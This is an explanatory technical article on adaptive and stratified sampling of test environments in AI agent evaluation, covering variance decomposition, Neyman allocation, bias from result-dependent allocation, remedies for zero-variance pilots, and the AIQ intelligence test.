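# Adaptive sampling of test environments in agent evaluation: variance reduction and shifts in what is measured

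## What an agent's average score measures

Adaptive sampling uses earlier results, or predictions of results, to decide which tests to run on an AI agent next. Evaluators use it because agent tests are slow and expensive, and many provide little information. For example, an agent that has just solved forty easy tasks in a row will probably solve the forty-first. Running fewer of those tasks and more of the less predictable ones can make a score more precise for the same money. But the agent then takes a different mix of tests from the one the evaluator set out to score it on. Sometimes a simple reweighting corrects for this. If nobody reweights the results, or if the data don't allow it, the final score describes performance on a different population of tests from the one it is reported for.

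### Agent, environment, run and score

An agent here is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, tracks state and turns the model's outputs into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of agent rankings, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences rather than noise. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete model–scaffold systems but, depending on the benchmark, only 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. An agent's score is therefore evidence about the model and scaffold together, and much weaker evidence about the model alone.

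An environment is one test situation, with a starting state and a rule for scoring the outcome. It might be a code repository with a bug to fix, or a mock airline database and a customer who wants a different flight. Most benchmarks call this a task. A run, also called a "rollout" or "trajectory", is one attempt by the agent at one environment. It usually yields a 1 for success or a 0 for failure.

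The average score is then an estimate of

$$V = \sum_{e} p(e)\,\mathbb{E}[R(e)]$$

where $R(e)$ is the result of a run in environment $e$, the expectation averages over whatever is random within the run, and $p(e)$ is the environment's share of the target distribution, the stated mix of environments that the score should describe. Statisticians call such a quantity the estimand. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, lists it as average-case performance, beside worst-case and best-case performance, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on agents with limited computing power, defines the value of an agent over a set of environments in the same way.

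The choice of $p$ is often undocumented. Averaging over a benchmark's tasks gives each task equal weight, but even then the average can be interpreted in two ways. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards agency's work on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two can have nearly the same value but quite different error bars.

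An invented example will make the arithmetic concrete. Suppose the target distribution consists of easy, medium and hard environments with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Agent A succeeds in 98% of runs on easy environments, 50% on medium ones and 5% on hard ones, and every environment within a group gives it the same chance. Its true average is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65. (Its worst-case performance is 0.05, which is a reminder of how much an average can hide.)

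### Two sources of noise

The simplest way to estimate that 0.65 is plain Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing $n$ environments at random from the target distribution, running the agent once in each, and taking the unweighted average of the scores. *Monte Carlo error I*, a set of lecture notes, defines the bias of an estimate as the gap between its expected value and the true value. The variance measures how much the estimate scatters around its expected value when the whole procedure is repeated. The mean-square error is the squared bias plus the variance. Plain sampling draws each environment with probability equal to its target share, so it has no bias and its mean-square error equals its variance.

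That variance has two parts. One comes from the environments drawn, since a sample with too many easy ones inflates the agent's score. The other comes from the run, since the same agent may succeed in an environment on one run and fail on the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the split from the law of total variance, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the parts data noise and prediction noise. For agent A, the two parts are as follows.

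| Group | Target share | Success rate | Run variance | Squared distance from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.1089 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.0225 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.3600 |
| Average, by target share | | 0.65 | 0.0943 | 0.1332 |

The run variance is the success rate times the failure rate. The two averages add up to 0.2275, which equals 0.65 × 0.35, the variance of a single success-or-failure result. Slightly less than 60% of agent A's variance therefore comes from which environment it was given.

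Run noise is substantial for real agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although nothing changed between runs. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in web software, one model's score on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, although the software started every run in the same state.

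Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token, doesn't really get rid of this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at temperature 0, where the choice should in theory be fixed. One of their agents also dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% of tasks solved, so the setting had in effect produced a different agent. Miller gives a theoretical reason for caution. In his example of true/false questions whose chances of a correct answer spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature 0 removes the run noise entirely but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one answer per question was already 1/4, so it doesn't fall, and repeated runs can no longer average any of it away.

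Repeating runs in the same environments reduces only the run part of the variance. With $K$ runs in each of $n$ environments, the variance of the average is the between-environment part plus $1/K$ of the run part, all divided by $n$. For agent A, 400 runs give a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 2.4 points if each run is in a different environment, and 4.0 points if there are four runs in each of 100 environments. Running the agent in new environments is therefore better than repeating runs, if new environments take no extra resources.

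If the target is instead the fixed list itself, only run noise remains once the agent has attempted every task, and only repeats can reduce it. On a fixed list of 500 environments in the target proportions, agent A's score would vary by about 1.4 points from pass to pass, much like the scores of real agents on SWE-bench Verified. As an estimate for the wider population, the same score has a standard error of 2.1 points. Wang warns that evaluators who measure noise only by rerunning the same tasks miss this additional error.

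### The price of halving the error

If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single result, the standard error of a plain Monte Carlo average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For agent A, $\sigma$ is about 0.48, so 100 runs give a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% interval of roughly 9 points either side of the score, which is too wide for most decisions. Reducing the standard error to 2.4 points takes 400 runs, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,275. The same scaling appears in a power analysis of repeated SWE-bench Verified passes cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), where detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 passes and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

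Adding 2,275 questions to a multiple-choice quiz costs very little, but agents are expensive to test because they work through many steps with browsers and command lines, often using hundreds of thousands of tokens per run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a standardised comparison of agents that took 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about 40,000 dollars, or a little under 2 dollars a run. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), this covered at most two scaffolds per benchmark and a single run per task for each configuration. Halving every standard error would take four times as many runs, which would bring the total to about 160,000 dollars.

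Ndzomga also broke down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark. The table gives the cost in US dollars of running one agent once on each full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost per pass | Highest cost per pass | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50-task version) | 50 | 163 | 1,600 | 3.26 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 66 | 510 | 1.47 |
| SciCode | 65 | 67 | 625 | 1.03 |
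| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 276 | 1,610 | 0.92 |
| GAIA | 165 | 140 | 2,829 | 0.85 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 22 | 180 | 0.44 |
| USACO | 307 | 56 | 276 | 0.18 |

The medians add up to 790 dollars for one agent and one pass through all seven. Costs vary widely around those medians. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to 32 dollars, depending on the model and scaffold. Agent A's 2,275 runs would cost about 7,400 dollars at that benchmark's median price and nearly 73,000 at its highest. The factor of four will hold even as token prices change and these dollar figures become outdated.

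More runs also reduce only some of the noise in an average score. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, because each benchmark included so few scaffolds.

The other way to shrink $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is to reduce $\sigma$ by choosing environments more cleverly than at random. Hernández-Orallo concludes that sampling in proportion to $p$ is not, in general, the best way to estimate an average over $p$.

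### What "informative" can mean

Adaptive samplers are usually said to pick the most informative environments, and this is where a good deal of confusion starts. Informative about what?

A run improves the precision of the average most when its result is hard to predict and its environment represents a large share of the target. Agent A's medium group makes up only 30% of the target but contributes about four-fifths of the run variance. A sampler designed for precision therefore shifts runs towards that group, then weights each group's average by its known share of the target to calculate the overall average.

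An evaluator who is looking for failures, rather than estimating an average score, learns little from seeing agent A fail another hard environment, because it fails nearly all of them. Its failures on easy environments may be the ones that matter, but they occur in only one easy run out of fifty. A plain sample of 100 runs, half of them easy, contains one such failure on average. It therefore makes sense to oversample the conditions that make these failures more likely. To estimate the failure rate from the resulting sample, the evaluator then has to apply importance weights, which scale each result down by how much the sampler favoured it.

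Comparing two agents requires environments where their results differ. An environment that both agents always solve costs money to run but doesn't help tell them apart, even if it makes up a large share of the target. Ndzomga treats predicting the order of agents and predicting their scores as separate problems because a small set of tasks can get the order right while getting the scores badly wrong.

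Finally, the aim may be to estimate an agent's ability. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, places agents' abilities and test items' difficulties on the same scale. In the simplest version, an item's information about ability is the agent's probability of success times its probability of failure, which is highest when the agent has an even chance. An adaptive test therefore keeps choosing items whose difficulty is close to the current ability estimate. The benefit is largest when the test is short. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), an adaptive test of 25 items had 22% lower error than a random subset of the same size, but random subsets caught up at roughly 55 items, and beyond 100 the two methods differed little.

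For agent A, a sampler designed to estimate the average and one designed to estimate ability would both concentrate on the medium environments, so the two could easily be confused. However, only the estimate of the average uses the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Recovering the average of 0.65 from an ability estimate requires trusting the model's predictions for all the environments that the agent didn't attempt.

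### Sampling shift and target shift

A sampling shift is a difference between the environments run and the target distribution. A target shift is a change in the distribution that the reported score describes. If we run agent A 100 times in each group and weight the three success rates by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected score is still 0.65, so only the sampling has shifted. If we instead report the plain average of the same 300 runs, the expected score is 0.51. That is the correct score for a population split equally among the three groups, so the target has shifted too.

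Sampling shift alone can improve an estimate. The weighted score from those 300 runs has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.8 for 300 runs drawn at random from the target. Hernández-Orallo gives a similar example with five clusters of 20 to 110 exercises, where the evaluator draws ten exercises from each cluster and multiplies the results by cluster size when estimating the average. Weighting corrects the shift only if the sampler reached every group that matters, because no weight can make up for a group with no runs.

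Target shift can also happen without a change in sampling. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, rescored the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified so that each of the 12 code repositories counted equally, instead of each of the 500 tasks. Scores moved by up to 12.0 points. Both the raw and rescored results are valid, the first for the released mix of tasks and the second for a mix in which every repository counts equally.

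An accidental shift is a problem because the usual error bar doesn't show it. The raw score of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.019, so its 95% interval is 0.47 to 0.55. More runs with the same equal split would only narrow that interval around 0.51.

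## Moving test runs to the most variable groups of environments

The weighting that recovered agent A's 0.65 from 300 equally split runs is the last step of stratified sampling. The evaluator divides the environments into non-overlapping groups, called strata, samples each one separately, then weights the group averages by their target shares and adds them up. The evaluator can assign runs to the strata where they reduce the error most instead of splitting them equally. The adaptive version uses the results so far to find those strata.

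### From strata to a weighted score

The evaluator first chooses the strata. Ideally, the agent's performance varies little within each stratum and as much as possible between strata. The evaluator could group environments by difficulty label, the time a task takes a person, or the success rates of earlier agents. In *TS-Neyman*, a paper on where to spend a limited number of evaluation labels, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) sorted online comments into fifths by a text classifier's confidence. The classifier's error rate fell from 31.2% in the least confident fifth to 2.1% in the most confident.

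Each stratum $k$ also needs a known target share $w_k$. For a finite benchmark, the evaluator can count the tasks. For a wider population, the shares may be partly guesswork, and a wrong share produces an error that more runs can't remove. If the true shares of agent A's easy, medium and hard environments were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, its true average would be 0.626. An evaluator who weighted them by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would still get 0.65 on average, however many runs they made.

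The rest of the procedure is a loop. The version below follows *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods* (Jourdain and Etoré, 2007). *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) later used this method to test agents.

1. Make some pilot runs in every stratum, for example in proportion to the shares.
2. Estimate $\sigma_k$, the standard deviation of a single result in stratum $k$, from all the runs made there so far.
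3. Divide the next batch of runs among the strata using these estimates, but give every stratum at least one.
4. Make the runs, pool them with the earlier ones, and go back to step 2 until the budget is spent.
5. Multiply each stratum's average by $w_k$ and add up the products.

If each run uses a freshly drawn environment, $\sigma_k$ includes both the differences between environments within the stratum and the noise of the runs. When results are binary (success or failure), $\sigma_k$ equals $\sqrt{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}$, where $\mu_k$ is the success rate in the stratum.

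### The optimal allocation

Suppose first that the evaluator fixes the number of runs $n_k$ in each stratum in advance. The average of $n_k$ independent results has variance $\sigma_k^2/n_k$. Multiplying it by $w_k$ multiplies the variance by $w_k^2$, and because the strata are independent of each other, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V) = \sum_k \frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{n_k}$$

The task is to make this as small as possible when the $n_k$ add up to $n$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer in one line:

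$$\Big(\sum_k w_k\sigma_k\Big)^2 = \Big(\sum_k \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sqrt{n_k}}\cdot\sqrt{n_k}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{n_k}\Big)\Big(\sum_k n_k\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the variance times $n$, so the variance can never fall below $(\sum_k w_k\sigma_k)^2/n$. It reaches that minimum when the two sets of terms are proportional, which means

$$n_k \propto w_k\sigma_k$$

Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives a stratum more runs if it makes up more of the target or if its results vary more.

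The same rule follows from asking where one extra run would reduce the variance most. In the notation used here, Morikawa and colleagues show that an extra run in stratum $k$ lowers the variance by $w_k^2\sigma_k^2/[n_k(n_k+1)]$, and that always choosing the stratum with the largest reduction gives the best whole-number allocation at every budget. If agent A has had 200 runs in proportion to the target (100 easy, 60 medium and 40 hard), one more medium run would reduce the variance about thirteen times as much as one more easy run and about five times as much as one more hard run.

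Runs rarely all cost the same. If a run in stratum $k$ costs $c_k$ and the total budget is $C$, the same inequality with $\sum_k c_k n_k = C$ gives

$$n_k \propto \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sqrt{c_k}}, \qquad \text{minimum variance} = \frac{\big(\sum_k w_k\sigma_k\sqrt{c_k}\big)^2}{C}$$

Because the rule divides by the square root of cost, a group whose runs cost four times as much gets half as many runs as it otherwise would, relative to the others. Suppose agent A's runs cost 1, 4 and 9 dollars on easy, medium and hard environments. Neyman allocation of 200 runs, which ignores these costs, would cost 806 dollars. For about the same money, the cost-aware rule allocates 113 easy, 121 medium and 23 hard runs, which lowers the standard error from 1.86 to 1.77 points. This gain is modest, so rough cost figures are enough.

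### Agent A with 200 runs

Agent A's standard deviations in the easy, medium and hard groups are 0.14, 0.50 and 0.22. Multiplying them by the target shares gives 0.070, 0.150 and 0.044, which add up to 0.264. Neyman allocation therefore puts 27%, 57% and 17% of the runs in the three groups, respectively. The last column of the table gives the number of plain Monte Carlo runs that would achieve the same precision.

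| Design | Easy | Medium | Hard | Standard error | Equivalent plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | about 100 | about 60 | about 40 | 0.034 | 200 |
| Proportional strata | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.022 | 480 |
| Equal split | 67 | 67 | 66 | 0.021 | 520 |
| Neyman allocation | 53 | 114 | 33 | 0.019 | 650 |

Most of this improvement comes from stratification rather than adaptivity. Proportional stratification involves nearly the same runs as plain sampling, but it fixes the number of easy environments instead of leaving it to chance, which removes 59% of the variance. Moving runs to the medium group removes another 11% of the original variance, and the remaining 30% is the minimum for these strata.

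Carpentier, Munos and Antos (2015), in *Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling*, give a formula for that second gain. The variance under proportional allocation exceeds the optimum by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_k(\sigma_k - \bar\sigma)^2, \qquad \bar\sigma = \sum_k w_k\sigma_k$$

which is the spread of the standard deviations across strata, divided by $n$. If every stratum is equally noisy, moving runs around achieves nothing. Success-or-failure results are often close to this case, because $\sigma_k$ stays between 0.4 and 0.5 for any success rate from 20% to 80%. Neyman allocation is much better than proportional allocation only if the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails in some strata. Unfortunately, these are also the strata in which a short pilot is least reliable.

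Agent A is a favorable example because its groups differ greatly from each other and vary little internally. On real data the gains can be much smaller. In one ablation in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), the squared error was 91% of that of uniform sampling with proportional strata and 84% with an approximate Neyman rule. Proportional allocation needs no variance estimates, which is why *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), a paper on reducing noise in estimates from quantum computers, uses it.

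The standard error also changes little near the optimal allocation. If the evaluator misjudged the standard deviations and ran 70 easy, 90 medium and 40 hard environments, the standard error would be 1.92 points instead of 1.86. So rough estimates of $\sigma_k$ are enough, as long as they aren't extremely wrong.

The two ways of carrying out step 3 give similar standard errors for the same reason. Suppose a first batch of 100 runs is proportional, with 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard, and happens to give the right standard deviations. Jourdain and Etoré's simpler rule divides the second batch in proportion to $w_k\sigma_k$, so the final counts are roughly 77, 86 and 37. Their other rule takes into account the runs already made and minimises the variance at the end of the batch. It adds only 3 easy runs, 84 medium and 13 hard, which brings the totals to the optimum of 53, 114 and 33. The standard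 error is 1.94 points with the simpler rule and 1.86 with the other.

### Two scores from the same 200 runs

With 53 easy, 114 medium and 33 hard runs, agent A should succeed about 52, 57 and 1.65 times. The raw score, which is total successes divided by total runs, has an expected value of

$$\frac{53 \times 0.98 + 114 \times 0.50 + 33 \times 0.05}{200} \approx 0.553$$

while the weighted score still has an expected value of 0.65.

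The sampling shift makes the weighted score precise without changing what it measures, but it causes a target shift of almost ten points in the raw score. An evaluator who applied the usual formula for a proportion to the raw score would also report a standard error of 0.035, which gives a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.62. This interval excludes the true average and is about twice as wide as it needs to be.

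### What goes wrong when results decide the allocation

The weighted score is unbiased under any allocation if the evaluator fixes every $n_k$ in advance, which was the assumption in the derivation. An adaptive sampler breaks that assumption because the number of runs in a stratum depends on the results there.

The resulting bias has an exact formula, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, proved for a very general class of samplers. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Here the options are strata. Let $N_k$ be the random number of runs in stratum $k$ and $\bar Y_k$ the average of their results. Each new run has expected value $\mu_k$ whatever happened before, so the expected total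 of the results is $\mathbb{E}[\bar Y_k N_k] = \mu_k\,\mathbb{E}[N_k]$. Writing the left-hand side as the product of the two expectations plus their covariance, and rearranging, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar Y_k] - \mu_k = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar Y_k, N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}$$

If good results lead to more runs, the average is biased downwards. If good results lead to fewer runs, it is biased upwards.

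*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017), by Nie and colleagues, explains intuitively why averages are biased downwards when a sampler favours options with high observed rewards. If an option's early results are low by chance, the sampler stops choosing it, and its average stays too low. If they are high by chance, the sampler keeps choosing it, and its average drifts back towards the true value.

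Sampling more from groups with higher estimated variance biases their estimated success rates in different directions. In the group that is hard for agent A, an early success raises the estimated variance and leads to more runs, so the bias is negative and the environments look harder than they are. In the easy group, an early failure raises the estimated variance and leads to more runs, so the bias is positive and the environments look easier than they are.

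To see the size of the effect in a simplified case, suppose the sampler makes ten pilot runs in each group and stops if all ten results are the same. Otherwise, it continues to the optimal total of 53 runs in the easy group or 33 in the hard group. The expected estimate is then 99.3% in the easy group, where the true success rate is 98%, and 2.9% in the hard group, where the true rate is 5%. The easy-group error adds 0.7 points to the overall score and the hard-group error subtracts 0.4, so the net bias is about a quarter of a point, which is small compared with the standard error of nearly two points. But the hard-group estimate, quoted by itself, would understate agent A's success rate in that group by two-fifths on average.

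The biases also happen to have opposite signs here. If an agent's success rate is below 50% in every stratum, all the biases are negative, so they add up instead of offsetting each other.

Carpentier and colleagues point out that the variance formula also no longer holds exactly once the counts are random, partly because the errors in different strata can become correlated. They show that this correlation disappears for their sampler if the results in each stratum have a symmetric distribution. For success-or-failure results, this requires a success rate of exactly 50%. Agent A's medium group has that rate, but the other two groups are far from it.

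All of these problems fade as the budget grows, as long as the sampler keeps sampling every stratum. Jourdain and Etoré proved that if every stratum gets at least one run per batch, their estimate converges to the true average, and its error is eventually as small as if the evaluator had known the best allocation from the start. An evaluator with enough runs can therefore use the ordinary confidence interval for a stratified average.

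*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), also by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, gives an example that shows why such a rule matters. A sampler draws once from the first of two options. If the result is extreme, it switches permanently to the second option; otherwise it stays with the first. The expected number of draws from the first option grows without limit, because the sampler usually stays. But there is a fixed chance that the average for that option will be based on a single extreme draw, however long sampling continues. A stratum therefore needs many runs in every test, not just on average.

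Deciding when to stop testing can also bias the measured success rate, even without adaptive allocation. Shin and colleagues calculate this bias for testing that stops at the first success. If the true success rate is $\mu$, the measured rate averages $\mu\ln(1/\mu)/(1-\mu)$. If an evaluator kept running agent A on hard environments until it solved one, the measured success rate would average 16% instead of the true 5%. Fixing the total number of runs in advance avoids this bias.

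### The zero-variance pilot

In the simplified case above, the main problem arises when every pilot run gives the same result. With ten pilot runs on hard environments, agent A has a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of failing all of them. The estimated success rate and standard deviation are then both zero. Neyman's rule multiplies the group's target share by its estimated standard deviation, so it allocates no further runs to the group and the estimates stay at zero.

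This is even more likely in the easy group, which has an 82% chance of ten successes in a row and therefore an estimated standard deviation of zero. In just under half of all tests, both groups have an estimate of zero, and the remaining 170 runs all go to the medium group.

For agent A, the immediate effect on the average is limited. A hard group frozen at 0% lowers the score by one point, and an easy group frozen at 100% raises it by the same amount. If both freeze, the errors happen to cancel out, but if only one does, the score is off by a point and a larger budget won't help. In a test with 2,000 runs, that error would be larger than the standard error under the optimal allocation, which would be 0.6 points.

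The error bar is also misleading. With final counts of 10, 180 and 10, the estimated standard error is 1.1 points, because the formula assigns zero variance to the two groups frozen at 10 runs. If the evaluator had chosen the same counts in advance, the true standard error would have been 2.8 points.

Morikawa and colleagues found much worse damage in a simulation with five strata, in which a model's error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. They compared several samplers with an oracle, which allocated runs using the true standard deviations. A sampler that estimated the variances from a small pilot and then divided the remaining budget had 3.8 to 38 times the oracle's squared error, depending on the budget. One that updated its estimates after every result, and always allocated runs according to them, had 4.7 to 79 times the oracle's error. Giving every stratum the same number of runs would have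 been far better, at 1.4 to 1.5 times. All the error rates were below 50%, so the estimates for frozen strata were likely to err in the same direction.

The results on the real comments were similar. The sampler that always relied on its estimates had 1.8 times the oracle's squared error with 100 labels and 34 times with 2,000. The ratio grew because a frozen error stays the same size while the oracle's error keeps shrinking. At the largest budget, this sampler had used 1,506 labels on the least confident fifth, compared with the oracle's 703.

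### Remedies and their costs

A longer pilot helps less with success-or-failure results than with continuous measurements. Morikawa and colleagues found that the same trusting sampler nearly matched the oracle once it had five pilot results per stratum instead of two, but the results in that experiment were continuous measurements, which are almost never all identical. For success-or-failure results with success rates near 0% or 100%, five is far too few. Agent A would need 59 pilot runs on hard environments to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%, but the optimal allocation gives that group only 33 runs in total.

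**Minimum allocations.** It is more practical to accept that some estimates will be zero and limit the harm they do. Carpentier and Munos, in *Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo*, discuss a sampler that makes about $\sqrt n$ runs in every group before relying on the estimates. With 200 runs, this is 14 per group, and agent A would still fail all 14 hard runs 49% of the time. A minimum tied to the target share is safer in a small test. If every group gets at least half its proportional allocation, the minimums are 50, 30 and 20 runs. Even if both outer groups then appear to have no variance, the final counts are 50, 130 and 20. An allocation fixed at those counts has a standard error of 1.91 points, compared with 1.86 for the optimal allocation.

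Such a minimum also limits the loss of precision for any other agent. If every stratum gets at least half its proportional number of runs, no term in the variance formula can be more than twice its value under proportional allocation, so the standard error is at most 1.41 times as large. The drawback is that some runs go to strata where the agent's results never vary. Those runs may still be worthwhile. Morikawa and colleagues warn that a sampler aimed only at the average can neglect small or uniform groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they recommend minimum quotas for that reason.

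**Upper confidence bounds.** Instead of a fixed minimum, the sampler can give each stratum the benefit of the doubt. The algorithm MC-UCB, which Carpentier and Munos introduced, starts with two runs per stratum. In the form that Carpentier and colleagues analyse, it then always makes the next run in the stratum with the largest value of

$$B_k = \frac{w_k}{n_k}\left(\hat\sigma_k + \frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{n_k}}\right)$$

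The second term in the brackets allows for error in the estimate $\hat\sigma_k$. It is large when a stratum has had few runs, so a stratum with ten identical results still gets more runs.

The effect of the allowance depends on $\beta$. For results between 0 and 1, the theoretical guarantee uses $\beta = \sqrt{5\ln n}$, which is 5.1 for 200 runs. The allowance is then still above 1 after 100 runs in a stratum, although the standard deviation of a success-or-failure result can't exceed 0.5. Agent A's results would therefore have little effect on how the sampler allocates runs. It would make roughly 85 easy, 70 medium and 45 hard runs, for a standard error of about 2.1 points, which is no better than an equal split. An evaluator with few runs has to choose a much smaller $\beta$ and give up the formal guarantee.

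MC-UCB also assigns more runs than the $\sqrt n$ rule to strata with no variance, on the order of $n^{2/3}$ according to Carpentier and Munos. In their experiment on pricing financial options, with 100,000 samples and five strata, the two approaches performed almost equally well. Both had about a sixth or less of the excess error of Jourdain and Etoré's method, which Carpentier and Munos ran with only three updates. Frequent updates seem to have mattered more than the exact form of protection, but they are awkward for agent tests, which often run many environments in parallel and may take hours to return a result.

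*TS-Neyman* allows for uncertainty in the variance estimates by using Thompson sampling. Before each new observation, it draws a plausible variance for every stratum from a probability distribution, then acts as if these draws were correct. A stratum with ten identical results still occasionally produces a sizeable draw, so the sampler returns to it. This kept the squared error within about 15% of the oracle's in the simulation with five strata, and within about 8% on the real comments. The theory assumes that results arrive immediately and one at a time, and Morikawa and colleagues acknowledge that delays and batches can affect the early allocations.

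A cruder version, which needs no special software, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group before estimating $\sigma_k$. Ten failures in ten runs then count as 1 success in 12, which gives a standard deviation of 0.28 instead of zero. If agent A's pilot shows no failures on easy environments and no successes on hard ones, the allocation is 81, 87 and 32 runs, with a standard error of 1.95 points. The imaginary results should affect only the allocation, not the score.

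**Separate pilot data.** None of these methods removes the bias completely, because the results still influence the counts. The evaluator can remove it by using the pilot only to set the allocation and computing the score from new runs. Given the pilot, the allocation is fixed, so the weighted score is exactly unbiased as long as every group gets at least one new run. A minimum allocation is therefore still essential, because the hard group's pilot estimate of zero would otherwise leave it with no new runs and no results in the final score.

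Discarding the 30 pilot runs from agent A's 200 raises the best possible standard error from 1.86 to 2.02 points. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on detecting when an agent has become worse, puts complex runs with leading models at 5 to 15 dollars each, so the discarded runs would cost between 150 and 450 dollars. Jourdain and Etoré call it a pity not to use the pilot runs. For a single average like agent A's, they are probably right, since discarding the runs removes a bias of about a quarter of a point but reduces precision in every test. Keeping the pilot data separate makes more sense if the evaluator wants to publish success rates for each group, or if the agent is weak in every group and the biases accumulate.

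Evaluators can often save pilot runs by using results from an earlier version of the agent instead. If they use those results only to decide how many runs each group gets, and leave them out of the score, the new results can't influence the allocation, so no bias arises. The new version may have different variances, but a moderate mismatch reduces precision only slightly, because precision changes little near the optimal allocation.

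### How many strata to use

Finer strata can be more uniform, which lowers the minimum variance, but the evaluator has to estimate a standard deviation for each one. In *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (2012), Carpentier and Munos proved that with $K$ strata and $n$ runs, the extra variance from not knowing the standard deviations can't, in the worst case, shrink faster than about $K^{1/3}/n^{4/3}$. Since the optimal variance shrinks as $1/n$, the relative increase is of order $(K/n)^{1/3}$. Halving it takes eight times as many runs per stratum.

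*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, describes the extreme case, in which every question is its own stratum with equal weight. Neyman allocation then assigns more queries to the questions where the model's success varies most between phrasings. This is reasonable for short questions that cost a fraction of a cent. When agent runs cost several dollars each, an evaluator could afford only a handful per environment, and most of the estimated variances would be zero. A few broad strata with dozens of runs each suit a budget like agent A's better.

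## The AIQ test, where the sampler moved away from the prior

The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test scores an agent on thousands of small simulated environments, each generated by a random computer program. Legg and Veness used adaptive stratified sampling to reduce the computation the test needed, then measured how far the sampler had moved from the target distribution, which they call a prior. The prior gives more weight to simple environments, but the sampler drew many of its samples from longer programs.

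### Random programs as environments

The prior comes from an attempt to define intelligence for any machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by experts and arrived at a formula for how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is bounded. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one.

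Nobody can calculate this sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no procedure can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Veness approximate it by sampling programs. They generate random bits until the bits form a complete program, so a given program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$ of being drawn. The agent runs once in each of $N$ sampled programs, and its estimated score is the average of the results. The average doesn't need the formula's weights because short programs are already sampled more often.

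Several programs can produce the same environment, and in AIQ all of them add to its weight, not just the shortest. This saves a lot of computation. The C-test, an older test of sequence prediction, required running more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

The programs are in BF, a language with eight one-character instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random symbol. In each round, the program can read the agent's actions and write a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. The two-symbol program `,.` simply copies an action to the reward, so the agent only has to find the action that pays best. Longer programs can be much harder to follow. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, a talk about replicating the test, gives this example, in which the final `#` marks the end:

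`+[[[+>]<<.,<%->]%,>-<],+[+>.,.%]+>.%%....<+#`

Another random bit determines whether the sign of all the rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

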